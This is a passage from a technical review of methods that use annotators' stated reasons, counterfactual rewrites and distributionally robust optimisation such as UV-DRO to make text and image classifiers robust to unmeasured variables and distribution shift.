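These leaks were deliberate, but RORA also compared two collections of human-written reasons for the same commonsense benchmark. ECQA scored 1.30, while CoS-E scored 0.398, only slightly more than the 0.325 for a bare restatement of the question and answer. So people can write informative reasons, but a whole collection may contain almost none.

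RORA could easily discard the useful part of additional reasons, though it might seem suited to those for the police stops, where the wording may have contained little more than the outcome. In the invented heart-disease example, the note "probably a smoker" helps predict the disease, so a small model would learn to use "smoker" as a predictor, and RORA would then treat the unmeasured variable as leakage. Jiang and colleagues note that words flagged by accident tend to survive the rewriting only if they aren't strongly correlated with the label, but "smoker" is strongly correlated with it. RORA also doesn't check whether a reason is true.

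### Reasons written by language models

A developer could avoid paying annotators by asking a language model for reasons, as ProCI does when it imputes confounders. By RORA's measure, a model's reasons can be better than people's. On StrategyQA, GPT-4's reasons scored 0.283 and GPT-3.5's 0.253, while the human-written facts scored 0.115 and two smaller models, Llama2-7B and Flan-T5 Large, scored 0.100 and 0.061. Crowdworkers who rated how much new information the models' reasons contained ranked the four models in the same order, although the correlation for individual reasons was only 0.36. The comparison with people is a bit unfair because the human entries are strings of facts with no reasoning steps between them. A reason can also make a true-or-false answer easier to predict without containing anything about an unmeasured variable.

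Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*, compared the words highlighted by models with those highlighted by people. They asked four open-weight models (Gemma3-12B, Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and Mistral-7B) to classify texts and mark the words behind each correct answer. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement.

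Kappa was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6 on English film reviews, where the human highlights came from about eight annotators per sentence in one set and two in another. It ranged from 0.12 to 0.48 on news articles about forced labour, where one or two people highlighted each article. It was higher for physical violence and excessive overtime, which have obvious keywords, than for the abuse of vulnerable workers. On climate claims it was 0.12 to 0.24, but the three annotators averaged only 0.36 among themselves, so human disagreement probably accounts for a good part of the gap.

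Brandl and Eberle also report that, in the forced-labour articles, people tended to mark personal accounts ("One year I was pregnant"), while the models more often marked organisations, places and figures. They first spotted this with the help of GPT-5, and the word statistics they then computed differ only slightly between people and models, so the finding is tentative.

Masking the words a model had marked generally reduced its confidence in the correct answer at least as much as masking the human highlights, especially for the first few words. The words the model marked were therefore ones its predictions depended on. Such highlights help explain a model, but a developer who used them to correct the same model would risk reinforcing the cues it already uses.

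Having people check the model's reasons may not solve this. In *Arguments that Alter Minds*, Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2025) collected 3,000 ratings of how plausible an answer to a commonsense question was, on a scale from 1 to 5. They showed people 200 answers, half of them correct, with reasons from GPT-4o for the answer, against it or both. Five people rated each combination. The comparison ratings without reasons came from an earlier study.

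Reasons against an answer lowered the average rating of correct answers by 1.39 points on social questions and 1.08 on general ones. Reasons in favour raised the ratings of wrong answers by 0.47 and 0.45 but lowered those of correct answers by 0.26 and 0.44, perhaps because arguing for something obvious makes it look doubtful. Showing reasons on both sides still lowered the ratings of correct answers by 0.75 and 0.65. Palta and colleagues also report an anchoring effect, in which high initial ratings were less likely to rise, though noise in the initial ratings could produce the same pattern.

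The raters judged plausibility and didn't write their own reasons. Also, Palta and colleagues chose GPT-4o because its reasons were the most convincing in a small pilot study. Still, if model-written arguments can change people's views on everyday common sense, annotators who review a model's guesses about hidden causes will probably shift towards those guesses too.

### Which faults are noise and which are bias

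None of these studies measured how faulty reasons affect protection against an unmeasured variable, so dividing the faults into noise and bias is an inference. In the closest test, Carton and colleagues deleted words at random, and the highlights lost their value gradually.

In the heart-disease example, the careful annotator wrote "probably a smoker" for 200 of the 1,000 thin patients, 120 of whom had heart disease. Suppose she forgets half of these notes at random. The remaining 100 supposed smokers still have a disease rate of 0.60, while the rate among supposed non-smokers rises from 0.10 to 0.16. The contrast is weaker, but training would still prepare the classifier for roughly the right shift. Now suppose she instead leaves out the note only for the 80 healthy patients, because good health doesn't seem to need explaining. She omits fewer notes than before, but all 120 remaining supposed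 smokers have heart disease, so "smoker" now means the same as "ill" in her notes.

Annotators' mistakes in marking words are probably random, as is their choice between several equally good reasons. Using more annotators per example would reduce the harm from this randomness, and variety in their reasons is useful for sampling hidden causes.

Label leakage is systematic because it follows the label by definition. Instructions that differ by label also have a systematic effect. Errors in model-written reasons are likely to be systematic too, since one model tends to repeat the same mistakes across the dataset. Collecting more reasons won't correct those mistakes, and it won't reveal a cause that no annotator thinks of.

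Group differences and personal habits partly average out if many people from a varied pool each explain a few randomly assigned files. If only four people explain everything, their habits affect the whole dataset, and if one of them handles all the files from one hospital, that person's habits can look like facts about the hospital. Random assignment at least makes these differences detectable. Annotators with similar files should mention smoking about equally often, so a large difference between them must come from the annotators and not the patients. However, this check would not detect leakage if all the annotators restate the label to the same degree.

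## Training a classifier to withstand shifts in the stated reasons

Srivastava and colleagues designed UV-DRO (distributionally robust optimisation over unmeasured variables) to make use of additional reasons. Instead of minimising the average loss in one population, the developer minimises the worst loss over a set of populations that the classifier might face. There are four steps:

1. Show crowdworkers each training input $x$ with its label $y$ and ask them for a reason. The reason $\bar{c}$ is a rough stand-in for the unmeasured variable $c$.
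2. Convert each reason into a vector, so that similar reasons lie close together.
3. Define the possible populations as all groups that make up at least a share $\alpha$ of the training data and differ from the rest only in their mix of inputs and reasons.
4. Fit a classifier that predicts $y$ from $x$ alone, with the lowest possible loss in the worst of these populations.

One experiment uses handwritten digits, some of them upside down. An image that looks like a 6 is either an upright 6 or an upside-down 9. If 10% of the training images are upside down and both digits are equally common, 90% of the images that look like a 6 are sixes. In a population where every image is upside down, all the images that look like a 6 are nines. The image and its rotation together determine the digit in both populations, so the stability condition holds with rotation as $c$.

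### Which populations to guard against

Earlier robust methods allowed any sufficiently large group of labelled examples:

$$\mathcal{P}_{x,y}^{\alpha} = \{Q_0 : p_{\text{train}}(x,y) = a\,Q_0(x,y) + (1-a)\,Q_1(x,y) \text{ for some } a \ge \alpha \text{ and some } Q_1\}$$

This approach treats the training data as a mixture of a group $Q_0$, which makes up a proportion $\alpha$ of the data and might one day be the whole population, and a remainder $Q_1$. But $Q_0$ may consist of examples picked by their labels. If a classifier gets 10% of the training examples wrong and $\alpha$ is 0.1, $Q_0$ could consist entirely of those errors, giving a worst-case error rate of 100%. In general, a classifier with error rate $e$ has a worst-case error rate of $e/\alpha$, capped at 1. Minimising this selects the classifier with the fewest errors on average. If no classifier gets $e$ below $\alpha$, they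 all have a worst-case error rate of 1.

With a graded loss, the same freedom makes training focus on noisy examples. Duchi, Hashimoto and Namkoong (2020) demonstrate this in *Distributionally Robust Losses for Latent Covariate Mixtures* by fitting a line through the origin to simulated data. In 85% of the data, $x$ is positive and $y$ equals $x$ plus a lot of random noise. In the other 15%, $x$ is negative and $y$ equals $-x$ exactly. Standard training fits the majority with a slope of 1, which gives an average error of 1 on the minority and about 0.8 on the majority. A slope near 0 would treat the two groups more evenly. Worst-case training over $(x,y)$ doesn't find it, because the largest errors are mostly on noisy points in the majority, which no line could predict.

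Choosing groups by $x$ alone avoids the noise but is too optimistic. It only covers covariate shift, so images that look like a 6 would still be sixes 90% of the time in every permitted population. UV-DRO is a compromise in which the groups may differ in both $x$ and $c$:

$$\min_\theta \sup_{Q_0 \in \mathcal{P}_{x,c}^{\alpha}} \mathbb{E}_{(x,c) \sim Q_0}\big[\, \mathbb{E}[\ell((x,y);\theta) \mid x, c]\, \big]$$

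The inner expectation is the average loss among examples with the same input and the same hidden variable. The supremum is over mixes of inputs and hidden variables, and gives the highest average loss. Suppose some images are illegible scrawls, split evenly between fours and nines both among the upright scrawls and among the upside-down ones. A worst-case group chosen by $(x,y)$ could contain only the scrawls that the classifier got wrong. In a group chosen by $(x,c)$, the scrawls must keep their even split of fours and nines, but the group can still consist entirely of upside-down images.

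### The estimator

Write $R(x,c)$ for the inner expectation. The worst-case loss is the average of $R$ over the worst share $\alpha$ of the population, which is equal to

$$\inf_\eta \left\{ \frac{1}{\alpha}\, \mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,c) - \eta)_+\big] + \eta \right\}$$

where $(\cdot)_+$ turns negative numbers into zero. Take ten equally common combinations of input and hidden variable, with average losses of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and seven lower values. If $\alpha$ is 0.2, the worst group consists of the first two, with an average loss of 0.8. The formula gives the same answer. With $\eta = 0.5$, the excesses over $\eta$ are 0.4 and 0.2, their contribution to the expectation is 0.06, and 0.06/0.2 + 0.5 = 0.8.

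In practice, nobody can compute $R$ directly, because an image usually occurs only once in the data, with one label. If the developer puts the loss on that single example in place of $R$, the result is the pessimistic $(x,y)$ version again. Duchi and colleagues show that repeated labels for the same input would solve this, but they are often impossible to get. Their alternative is to assume that $R$ changes smoothly, so that similar examples can fill in for repeated ones. Srivastava and colleagues apply this to inputs and reasons together. With $n$ training examples and $\ell_i$ as the loss on example $i$, their estimate of the worst-case loss is

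$$\inf_{\eta \ge 0,\; B \ge 0}\; \frac{1}{\alpha}\left[\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\ell_i - \sum_{j=1}^{n}(B_{ij} - B_{ji}) - \eta\Big)_+^2\right)^{1/2} + \frac{L}{n}\sum_{i,j=1}^{n}\big(\lVert x_i - x_j\rVert + \lVert c_i - c_j\rVert\big)B_{ij}\right] + \eta$$

(The paper's printed version applies $1/\alpha$ only to the first term in the brackets, which is equivalent to rescaling $L$.) The developer minimises this over the classifier's parameters as well.

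Any example whose loss is below the cutoff $\eta$ after the adjustment by $B$ contributes nothing, so training concentrates on the hard cases.

The transport matrix $B$ helps distinguish examples that are hard to classify from those whose loss is high by chance. Its entry $B_{ij}$ is the amount of loss moved from example $i$ to example $j$, with a penalty proportional to the distance between them. Suppose the data consist of two identical scrawls with the same reason but different labels, and the losses are 2 and 0. Moving one unit of loss from the first to the second incurs no penalty and leaves 1 on each. With $\eta = 0$, the square-root term falls from 1.41 to 1, because the high loss was an accident of one label. If both losses had been 2, moving loss between them would not have lowered the term, and both examples would still count as hard. Similarly, the loss on an upside-down 9 stays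 high if the classifier also fails on its neighbours, which are other upside-down nines with similar reasons.

The constant $L$ sets the penalty for moving loss. In the example with losses of 2 and 0, moving loss is worthwhile only if $L$ times the distance between the scrawls is below about 1.41. At $L = 0$, every loss can spread over the whole dataset, which gives standard training. As $L$ grows without limit, the estimate becomes the $(x,y)$ version. In a simulation by Duchi and colleagues, intermediate values of $L$ spanning several orders of magnitude beat the $(x,y)$ version. The units also matter because the formula adds the distance between inputs to the distance between reasons. If the first is many times larger, the reasons will hardly affect the result.

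The share $\alpha$ is the developer's guess at how small the future population might be within the training data. A smaller value protects against more extreme shifts but makes training more cautious. Because the formula squares the excesses, it covers any group with a share of at least $\alpha^2$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value used in all three experiments, it covers groups as small as 4% of the data.

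The theory guarantees only that the estimate approaches the true value at a rate of $n^{-1/d}$, where $n$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the number of dimensions, so halving the error in ten dimensions could take about 1,000 times as much data. Duchi and colleagues found that their version without reasons did much better in simulations. In 50 dimensions with more than 1,000 examples, it had a lower loss on the worst 5% of the population than both standard training and the $(x,y)$ version.

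### Collecting the reasons and comparing them

Srivastava and colleagues recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks. For the digits, workers saw an image with its label and answered the question "What transformation do you think happened to the image?" For the police stops, they read a description of the stop and whether it ended in an arrest, then wrote which factors they thought had led to that outcome. Workers answered both questions in free text, and the digit workers received no list of possible transformations. The question about police stops is more open, but the digit question reveals that the hidden variable is a transformation, so the digit experiment can't show whether people would have thought of rotation on their own.

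The researchers did three things to reduce noise. They had each worker annotate many examples, so that someone who wrote "turn" for one rotated image would probably write "turn" for the next. They converted the answers into vectors with Sent2Vec, a sentence-embedding tool that places sentences with similar meanings close together. They also collected two answers per example and averaged the cosine distances, which depend on the angle between two vectors.

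Averaging makes sense when both workers describe the same thing in different words, as with "rotated 180 degrees" and "it was rotated", but less sense when they name different causes. If one worker blames racism and the other drugs, the averaged distances place the stop somewhere between the two, whereas the theory requires a random draw of $c$ given $x$ and $y$.

For the digits, the sentence distances closely matched the true transformations. The main confusion was over the digit 8, which looks the same upside down.

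### What imperfect reasons can cost

Proposition 2 of Srivastava and colleagues bounds the damage from training on stated reasons instead of the true variable. Let $R_L(\theta)$ be the estimator's target with the true $c$ and unlimited data, and let $\bar\theta^*$ be the parameters that are best according to the stated reasons $\bar{c}$. Suppose a function $f$ translates values of the true variable into reasons, and a function $g$ translates reasons back. These functions can stretch distances by factors of at most $K_f$ and $K_g$. If no loss exceeds $M$, then

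$$R_L(\bar\theta^*) - \inf_\theta R_L(\theta) \;\le\; (K_f K_g - 1)\inf_\theta R_L(\theta) + \frac{LM}{\alpha}\,(A_f K_g + A_g)$$

$$A_f = \mathbb{E}\,W_1\big(\bar{c} \mid x,y\,;\; f(c) \mid x,y\big), \qquad A_g = \mathbb{E}\,W_1\big(c \mid x,y\,;\; g(\bar{c}) \mid x,y\big)$$

The left side is the extra robust loss from relying on the reasons. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions, which is the least average distance probability has to move to turn one into the other.

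The factor $K_f K_g - 1$ measures distortion. If images could be rotated by any angle, two images whose angles differ by 10 degrees should get more similar descriptions than two whose angles differ by 90. "Rotated 170 degrees" and "upside down" mean nearly the same thing, but a sentence-embedding tool may place them far apart, and training would then treat similar rotations as unrelated. The factor is zero if distances between reasons exactly match distances between angles.

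The terms $A_f$ and $A_g$ measure wrong or incomplete reasons. "It was rotated" leaves out the angle, and "no transformation" is wrong for an upside-down 9. The bound also counts some harmless errors. If workers describe every 8 as upright, the distribution of their answers is wrong, but the classifier receives practically the same pixels either way.

The bound is very loose. For example, if there are two categories, upright and upside down, at a distance of 1 from each other, and the reasons are wrong for 10% of the images, then $A_f$ and $A_g$ are both 0.1 with no distortion. With $L = 1$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the settings for the digits, the bound is $5M \times 0.2 = M$, and the robust loss can't exceed $M$ anyway. So the proposition identifies what can go wrong but doesn't help predict how badly.

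Srivastava and colleagues measured the effect of mismatched reasons by shuffling some of them among the examples. Accuracy fell roughly linearly as the shuffled share rose from 0 to 75% ($R^2$ of 0.89 for the digits and 0.91 for the police stops). Shuffling only imitates random mistakes, so this is weak evidence about systematic ones, such as reasons that restate the label.

### A simulation with patients who lie

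In the first experiment, which involved no annotators, Srivastava and colleagues simulated 1,000 patients with two measurements related to pregnancy. For simplicity, the outcome $y$ is a normally distributed number and the model is a linear regression. The patient's report $x_1$ equals $y$ if she is truthful and $-y$ if she lies. The clinical measurement $x_2$ equals $y$ plus noise. The unmeasured variable is whether the patient lies, which adolescents do more often than adults. The share of liars ranged from 5% to 80% in training and was always 80% at test time.

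We can calculate the weights and errors directly if we read the stated spreads (2 for $y$ and 4 for the noise) as variances. With 5% liars in training, standard training gives a weight of 0.82 to the patient's report and 0.09 to the clinical measurement. The resulting model has a mean squared error of about 4.9 among the test patients, whereas predicting 0 for everyone would give 2. A model that ignored the report and gave the clinical measurement a weight of 1/3 would have an error of 1.33, however many patients lied.

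In the experiment, UV-DRO consistently gave more relative weight to the clinical measurement than standard training, and its test loss was lower across a wide range of training mixes, as long as the researchers used the label when drawing $c$. The simulation confirms that the method can work under ideal conditions, but the test is an easy one because $x_1$ and $y$ together reveal exactly who lied.

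### Upside-down digits

The second experiment used logistic regression on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with all test images upside down. Srivastava and colleagues first gave UV-DRO the true rotation of every training image, which they call the oracle setting. With 5% of the training images transformed, UV-DRO was 15 percentage points more accurate than the baselines, and its advantage remained substantial until the share reached 60%. The baselines were standard training with and without a penalty on large weights, worst-case training over $(x,y)$, and worst-case training over $x$ alone.

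They then replaced the true rotations of 4,000 training images with workers' answers. About 10% of these images were upside down and another 10% were partly erased. The police-stop experiment had a similar design.

| Accuracy on the shifted population | Digits | Police stops |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 43% | 60.5% |
| Worst-case training without reasons | 41–43% | no gain over standard |
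| UV-DRO with shuffled reasons | 42% | no gain over standard |
| UV-DRO with workers' reasons | 48% | 62% |
| UV-DRO with the true variable | 52% | about 64% |

The shuffled reasons are the most useful control. UV-DRO has more settings to tune than standard training and uses a different loss function, and either difference might have produced the gain. But the gain disappeared when the loss stayed the same and the same sentences were attached to the wrong images, so the content of the reasons must have mattered.

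Even so, 48% is poor for digit recognition. Turning an image upside down only rearranges its pixels, so a logistic regression trained entirely on upside-down digits would do as well on them as an ordinary one does on upright digits. The task was difficult in this experiment because the training set contained only about 400 upside-down images and a single linear model had to handle both orientations. A developer who repeatedly saw "rotated" in the workers' answers could turn more training images upside down, without any new annotation. The researchers didn't compare UV-DRO with this approach.

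The rotation was also independent of the digit, so it wasn't a confounder. It changed what the pixels meant, as lying did in the simulation. Both experiments test protection against an unmeasured variable, but neither has a common cause, like the hospital in the pneumonia data, that links an irrelevant feature to the label.

These results also do not show how much the protection reduces accuracy on upright digits, because every test image was upside down. With related methods, the drop can be noticeable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested group DRO, which minimises the loss of the worst-off group when the groups are known, on small training sets, mostly of 800 examples. On one dataset, it made the classifier more accurate for minority groups but less accurate for majority groups. On another, it improved accuracy for the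 minority while accuracy for the majority stayed high.

### Police stops in Manhattan and Brooklyn

The third experiment used real records of police stops in New York from 2003 to 2014. The task was to use officers' recorded reasons for a stop, such as "furtive movements", to predict whether the stop led to an arrest. The unmeasured variable was the borough. Srivastava and colleagues trained logistic regressions mostly on stops in Manhattan and tested them on stops in Brooklyn.

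When given the true borough, UV-DRO gained just under 4 points for most of the training mixes they tried, which contained between 10% and 60% Brooklyn stops. To test workers' reasons instead, they fixed the Brooklyn share at 20% and collected reasons for 2,000 stops, and the gain was 1.5 points. This gain is small and comes from a single sample with about 400 Brooklyn stops, so another sample might well give a different figure.

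Workers rarely guess a borough outright, but their answers might still reflect differences between boroughs. A model that predicted the borough from selected words associated "discrimination", "racist" and "homeless" with Brooklyn, and "weapon", "gang" and "drug" with Manhattan.

However, this result may have a simpler explanation. The workers saw each person's race and gender as well as the officer's observations, but the classifier received only the observations. The workers' reasons could therefore have helped partly by conveying race and gender, which were already in the records. The researchers report no test of UV-DRO with race and gender in place of the reasons, which they would have needed to rule this out. If that version had worked equally well, paying workers for reasons would have been unnecessary.

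In their abstract, Srivastava and colleagues report improvements of 5–10% on the digits and 1.5–5% on the police stops. The lower figures are the gains in percentage points from workers' reasons over standard training. The upper figures seem to refer to UV-DRO with the true variable, although they don't match exactly, since that gain was 9 points in the comparison with 4,000 digits and just under 4 for the police stops. A developer who has to rely on annotators should expect gains near the lower figures, which are a little over half of the gain with the true variable for the digits and nearly half for the police stops.

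The researchers also chose the shifts, and the conditions suited the method. They knew which variable would change, and the training data already included the test population. They tuned the settings on held-out examples but don't say whether these came from the original or the shifted population. This matters because a developer preparing for an unknown population has no examples from it to tune on.

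### Cost

Srivastava and colleagues used small training sets because each example needs two answers, which came to 8,000 answers for the digits and 4,000 for the police stops. They compare UV-DRO with standard training on the same examples, not with standard training on the larger dataset that the same money would have bought. The comparison therefore doesn't establish the fourth premise, that UV-DRO outperforms standard training at equal cost.

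The best alternative use of the money depends on the shift. More labels from Manhattan would probably do little for Brooklyn, but even a few hundred from Brooklyn could help a lot. Recording the borough of each stop would be cheaper than paying two people to suggest causes for it, and would give the oracle's gain of almost 4 points instead of 1.5. UV-DRO makes most sense when the developer has no data from the population where the classifier will be used, and either can't measure the relevant variable or doesn't know which one it is.

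### Hidden variables without annotators

A developer can also protect against an unmeasured variable without asking anyone what it is. Duchi and colleagues assume a limit $\delta$ on how much knowing the hidden variable could change the expected loss for any input. At $\delta = 0$, training protects only against changes in the inputs, and as $\delta$ grows, it approaches the pessimistic $(x,y)$ version. In their simulation, a larger $\delta$ worked better when the hidden variable had a larger effect. This method needs no annotation, but the developer has to guess $\delta$, and $\delta$ does not identify which examples share a hidden cause.

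The closest later work takes a similar route. Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, make the same kind of stability assumption as Srivastava and colleagues, but they also require unlabelled texts from the new population. They first estimate the loss there by adjusting for the differences visible in the texts, and then add a margin for hidden ones:

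$$\text{worst-case loss} = \text{adjusted loss} + \rho\, C_Y C_D\, \sigma\, \nu$$

The data determine $\sigma$, the error in predicting labels or losses from the visible text, and $\nu$, which reflects how far the visible texts of the two populations differ. The developer has to supply $C_Y$, $C_D$ and $\rho$. $C_Y$ describes how much the hidden variables would help to predict the outcome, $C_D$ describes how much they would help to tell the two populations apart, and $\rho$ describes how closely these two effects are related. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating plausible values by checking how much a richer representation of the text adds.

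They tried this on two real datasets. In one, the model rated the sentiment of sentences, and the writers' intended sentiment was positive in training and negative at test time. In the other, the model learned to detect hate speech on Reddit and was tested on Gab, another social network. As they raised the product $\rho C_Y C_D$ from zero, performance on the new population first improved and then declined. The best value was about 0.8 for sentiment and 0.06 for hate speech, so the right amount of caution varies a lot between tasks, and too much does harm. UV-DRO has the same difficulty with $\alpha$ and $L$.

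### Neural networks

All of these experiments trained linear or logistic models. (Lin and colleagues also applied their bound to GPT-4.1, but only to evaluate the model.) No one appears to have published a replication of UV-DRO or an extension of it to neural networks. One obstacle is the transport matrix, which has an entry for every pair of training examples: 16 million entries for 4,000 images and a trillion for a million.

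Researchers who work with neural networks have mostly sorted the examples into groups instead. Group DRO minimises the largest of the groups' average losses, so the developer needs a group label for every training example. *Just Train Twice* (2021) removes that requirement by training a model normally, giving extra weight to the examples it got wrong, and then training again. This works if most of those errors come from groups in which the spurious correlation fails. If many are mislabelled examples, the second round will concentrate on noise, much like worst-case training over $(x,y)$.

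*Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (2023) is closer to UV-DRO in approach, because it gives each example a probability of belonging to each group instead of a fixed membership. The paper tests the method on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures in which the background usually matches the type of bird. With group labels for only 5% of the validation set, the method's accuracy on the worst group was 13.2 points higher than that of Just Train Twice.

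Human input can also require much less work than writing a reason for every example. In *Label Efficient Group Robustness via Out of Distribution Concept Curation* (2024), the developer chooses a concept that might mislead the model and supplies example images of it, which the method uses to infer the groups. The paper reports that images generated from two lines of prompts gave results competitive with methods that require tens of thousands of manual labels. But the developer has to suspect the right concept in advance, whereas crowdworkers who write free text may name one the developer hadn't considered.

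A developer could combine the two approaches by collecting reasons for a few hundred examples, reading and sorting them into categories such as "rotated" and "partly erased", and training a neural network with group DRO on those categories. This would need far fewer annotations than UV-DRO and no transport matrix, but someone would still have to assign the remaining examples to categories.

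## Rewriting the reason to change the label

A developer can also change the data instead of the training procedure, by training on each example together with a copy edited so that its correct label changes. The editor changes the words that an annotator would highlight as the reason for the label and keeps the rest. The text that stays the same then appears equally often with the old label and the new one, so nobody has to guess the hidden cause of the spurious correlation.

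### The arithmetic on 100 reviews

In a hypothetical set of 100 film reviews, the word "horror" appears in 40 of the 50 negative reviews and 10 of the 50 positive ones, so a classifier will treat it as a sign of a negative review. An editor then reverses the verdict of every review but keeps the genre.

| Reviews containing "horror" | Negative | Positive | Share negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Originals | 40 | 10 | 0.8 |
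| Flipped versions | 10 | 40 | 0.2 |
| Both together | 50 | 50 | 0.5 |

In the combined set of 200 reviews, "horror" no longer predicts the label on its own. Neither does any other word the editor leaves in place, including actors' names and words nobody suspected. Reweighting the original reviews by genre would remove only the correlation between genre and label.

Words that express a reviewer's verdict still predict the label if the edits remove them from the flipped versions. For example, if "mind numbing" appears in 30 negative reviews and no positive ones, and a good editor removes it from all 30 flipped versions, every review that contains it is still negative. If it instead survives in 6 flipped versions that are labeled "positive" anyway, "horror" is still evenly split between positive and negative reviews, but only 30 of the 36 reviews with "mind numbing" are negative. Failed edits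 therefore weaken the evidence that the classifier should use, so it matters how often the edited text really fits its new label.

### Deleting the reason

The first version of the idea deleted the reason without replacing it. In 2007, Omar Zaidan, Jason Eisner and Christine Piatko took documents in which annotators had highlighted their reasons, removed the highlighted words to make "contrast" documents, and trained a classifier to tell the two apart. For a linear classifier, which adds up one weight per word, this becomes a margin constraint:

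$$y_i\,(w \cdot x_i - w \cdot v_i) \;\ge\; \mu\,(1 - \xi_i), \qquad \xi_i \ge 0$$

Here $x_i$ holds the word counts of document $i$, $v_i$ those of its contrast document, and $w$ the weights. The label $y_i$ is 1 for a positive document and −1 for a negative one. A positive document must score at least $\mu$ higher than its contrast document, and a negative one at least $\mu$ lower. The slack $\xi_i$ allows exceptions, and training penalizes larger ones more.

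For "a mind numbing horror film", $x_i$ and $v_i$ differ only in the words "mind" and "numbing". The constraint therefore requires the weights of these two words to add up to $-\mu$ or less. The word "horror" occurs in both documents, so it cancels out.

This method uses human reasons directly, but it never changes a label. Removing "mind numbing" from a review makes it less clearly negative, but not positive. The training set still has 40 negative horror reviews and 10 positive ones, so the constraint gives the classifier something better to rely on without removing the correlation between horror and negative reviews. Kaushik and colleagues add that highlights are easier to collect than rewritten texts, but that how to use them in a neural network is less clear because its features aren't neatly separated.

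### Paying people to rewrite

Kaushik and colleagues asked crowdworkers to revise film reviews so that the opposite label applied, while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. Two workers edited each of 2,500 reviews. The researchers inspected every result over four weeks and rejected about 2%, either as spam or because the sentiment hadn't changed. That left 2,440 pairs of original and revised reviews, with 1,707 used for training, 245 for validation and 488 for testing.

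Each revision cost \$0.65. The whole study, which included a second task on sentence pairs, cost \$10,778.14.

Some workers swapped adjectives, but others made changes that can't be found in a dictionary. One put "realistic" in scare quotes, another turned "is fantastic" into "is supposed to be fantastic", and another changed a rating from 3 stars to 8. Two workers editing the same review often changed different places. On average, both had changed only 25.5% of the positions that either had changed. The overlap was 41.6% in the shortest reviews and 16.2% in the longest. An edit therefore captures one person's way of reversing the verdict, usually out of several possible ways.

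The workers never explicitly marked their reasons, but a reader can identify them by comparing the two versions. In that sense, the method uses a human reason for every example.

The table shows the accuracy of a linear support vector machine and BERT on original reviews and on reviews that workers had rewritten to change the label.

| Training reviews | Linear, original | Linear, flipped | BERT, original | BERT, flipped |
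|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 80.0 | 51.0 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 flipped | 58.3 | 91.2 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| 1,700 of each | 83.7 | 87.3 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
| 3,400 original | 85.1 | 54.3 | 90.2 | 86.1 |
| 19,000 original | 87.8 | 60.9 | 93.2 | 88.3 |
| 19,000 original, 1,700 flipped | 87.8 | 76.2 | 93.2 | 93.9 |

In the second row, the linear model trained only on flipped reviews did badly on originals, so flipped reviews aren't cleaner data in themselves. The invented set would lead one to expect this, since "horror" points to praise in its flipped versions. Only training on both kinds of review removes the correlation. Compared with training on the same number of original reviews, the linear model lost 1.4 points on originals and gained 33 on flipped reviews, while BERT lost 1.7 and gained 9. Adding more original reviews didn't have the same effect, as even 19,000 of them only got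 the linear model to 60.9% on flipped ones.

However, the same pool of workers, following the same instructions, produced the flipped reviews for both training and testing. A classifier can do well on the test reviews partly by learning how these workers edit. For instance, they often inserted "great", "best" and "amazing" to make a review positive, and BERT could tell original from revised reviews with 77.3% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. These test results therefore don't establish whether the gains carry over to other kinds of text.

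In another test, Kaushik and colleagues deleted the edited passages from the training reviews and kept the labels. The linear model still got 57.8% of intact test reviews right and an older kind of neural network, a Bi-LSTM, got 60.2%. The words that workers left alone therefore did carry some information about the label, though not much. (BERT got 49.2%, so it learned nothing useful from them.)

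The second task is a more direct check on the arithmetic. The classifier labels pairs of short texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral, as in E-SNLI. In the original data, the labels can be partly predicted from the wording of the second text alone. A Bi-LSTM given only the second text got 60.2% right after training on 8,300 original pairs, compared with 34.7% for always choosing the most common label.

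The workers rewrote either text to fit each of the other two labels, so the same second text could occur under all three labels. Other workers then checked the new labels, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. When Kaushik and colleagues trained the one-text Bi-LSTM on 8,300 pairs that included these revisions, its accuracy on original pairs fell to 44.0%. This drop is good because a classifier shouldn't be able to do the task from one text. But BERT, which received both texts, also lost 4.3 points on original pairs compared with training on 8,300 original pairs, and gained 20 points on pairs in which workers had revised the first text.

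### Swapping in antonyms

Wang and Culotta (2020), in *Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via Automatically Generated Counterfactuals*, tried to replace human workers with a dictionary of antonyms. One example is the book review "This was a free book that sounded boring to me". Their classifier had learned to associate "free" with a negative label because readers often mention it in negative reviews. Changing "boring" to "interesting" and the label to "positive" creates a positive example that contains "free".

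The difficult part is to know that "boring" is the word to change. The program works in four steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier and list the words with the largest weights.
2. For each listed word, look for a review with the opposite label that is nearly identical once the program removes one listed word from each. "This was an amazing book" and "This was a boring book" match closely.
3. Keep the word if its best match has a similarity above 0.95, according to BERT's representation of the remaining text.
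4. Replace all such words in a review with antonyms and reverse the label.

This method found 32 words for the film reviews, and human annotators agreed that 27 of them were reasons for a verdict. This version of the program needs no human reasons. In two other versions, people chose the words, either from the classifier's list or from the whole vocabulary. Their choices are a limited kind of human reason, given once per word and applied to every review that contains it.

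| Flipped reviews added to training | Accuracy on original reviews | Accuracy on workers' flipped reviews |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.6 | 61.5 |
| Antonyms for words the program found | 74.2 | 74.4 |
| Antonyms for 65 words people chose from the list | 76.0 | 81.8 |
| Antonyms for 282 words people chose from the vocabulary | 77.3 | 85.7 |
| Crowdworkers' rewrites | 81.8 | 86.9 |

With 282 words, the antonym program came within about a point of the crowdworkers on flipped reviews. In another test, the gains levelled off after about 100 words. Choosing 100 words is far less work than rewriting 1,700 reviews.

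All three antonym versions lost accuracy on original reviews. Wang and Culotta attribute this to the new classifier relying less on the spurious correlations, which still hold in the original test data. But the crowdworkers' rewrites break the same correlations, and training on them didn't lower accuracy on the originals. A neural network showed the same pattern. Its accuracy fell from 81.1% to 69.1% with the program's own words and rose to 81.4% with the crowdworkers' rewrites.

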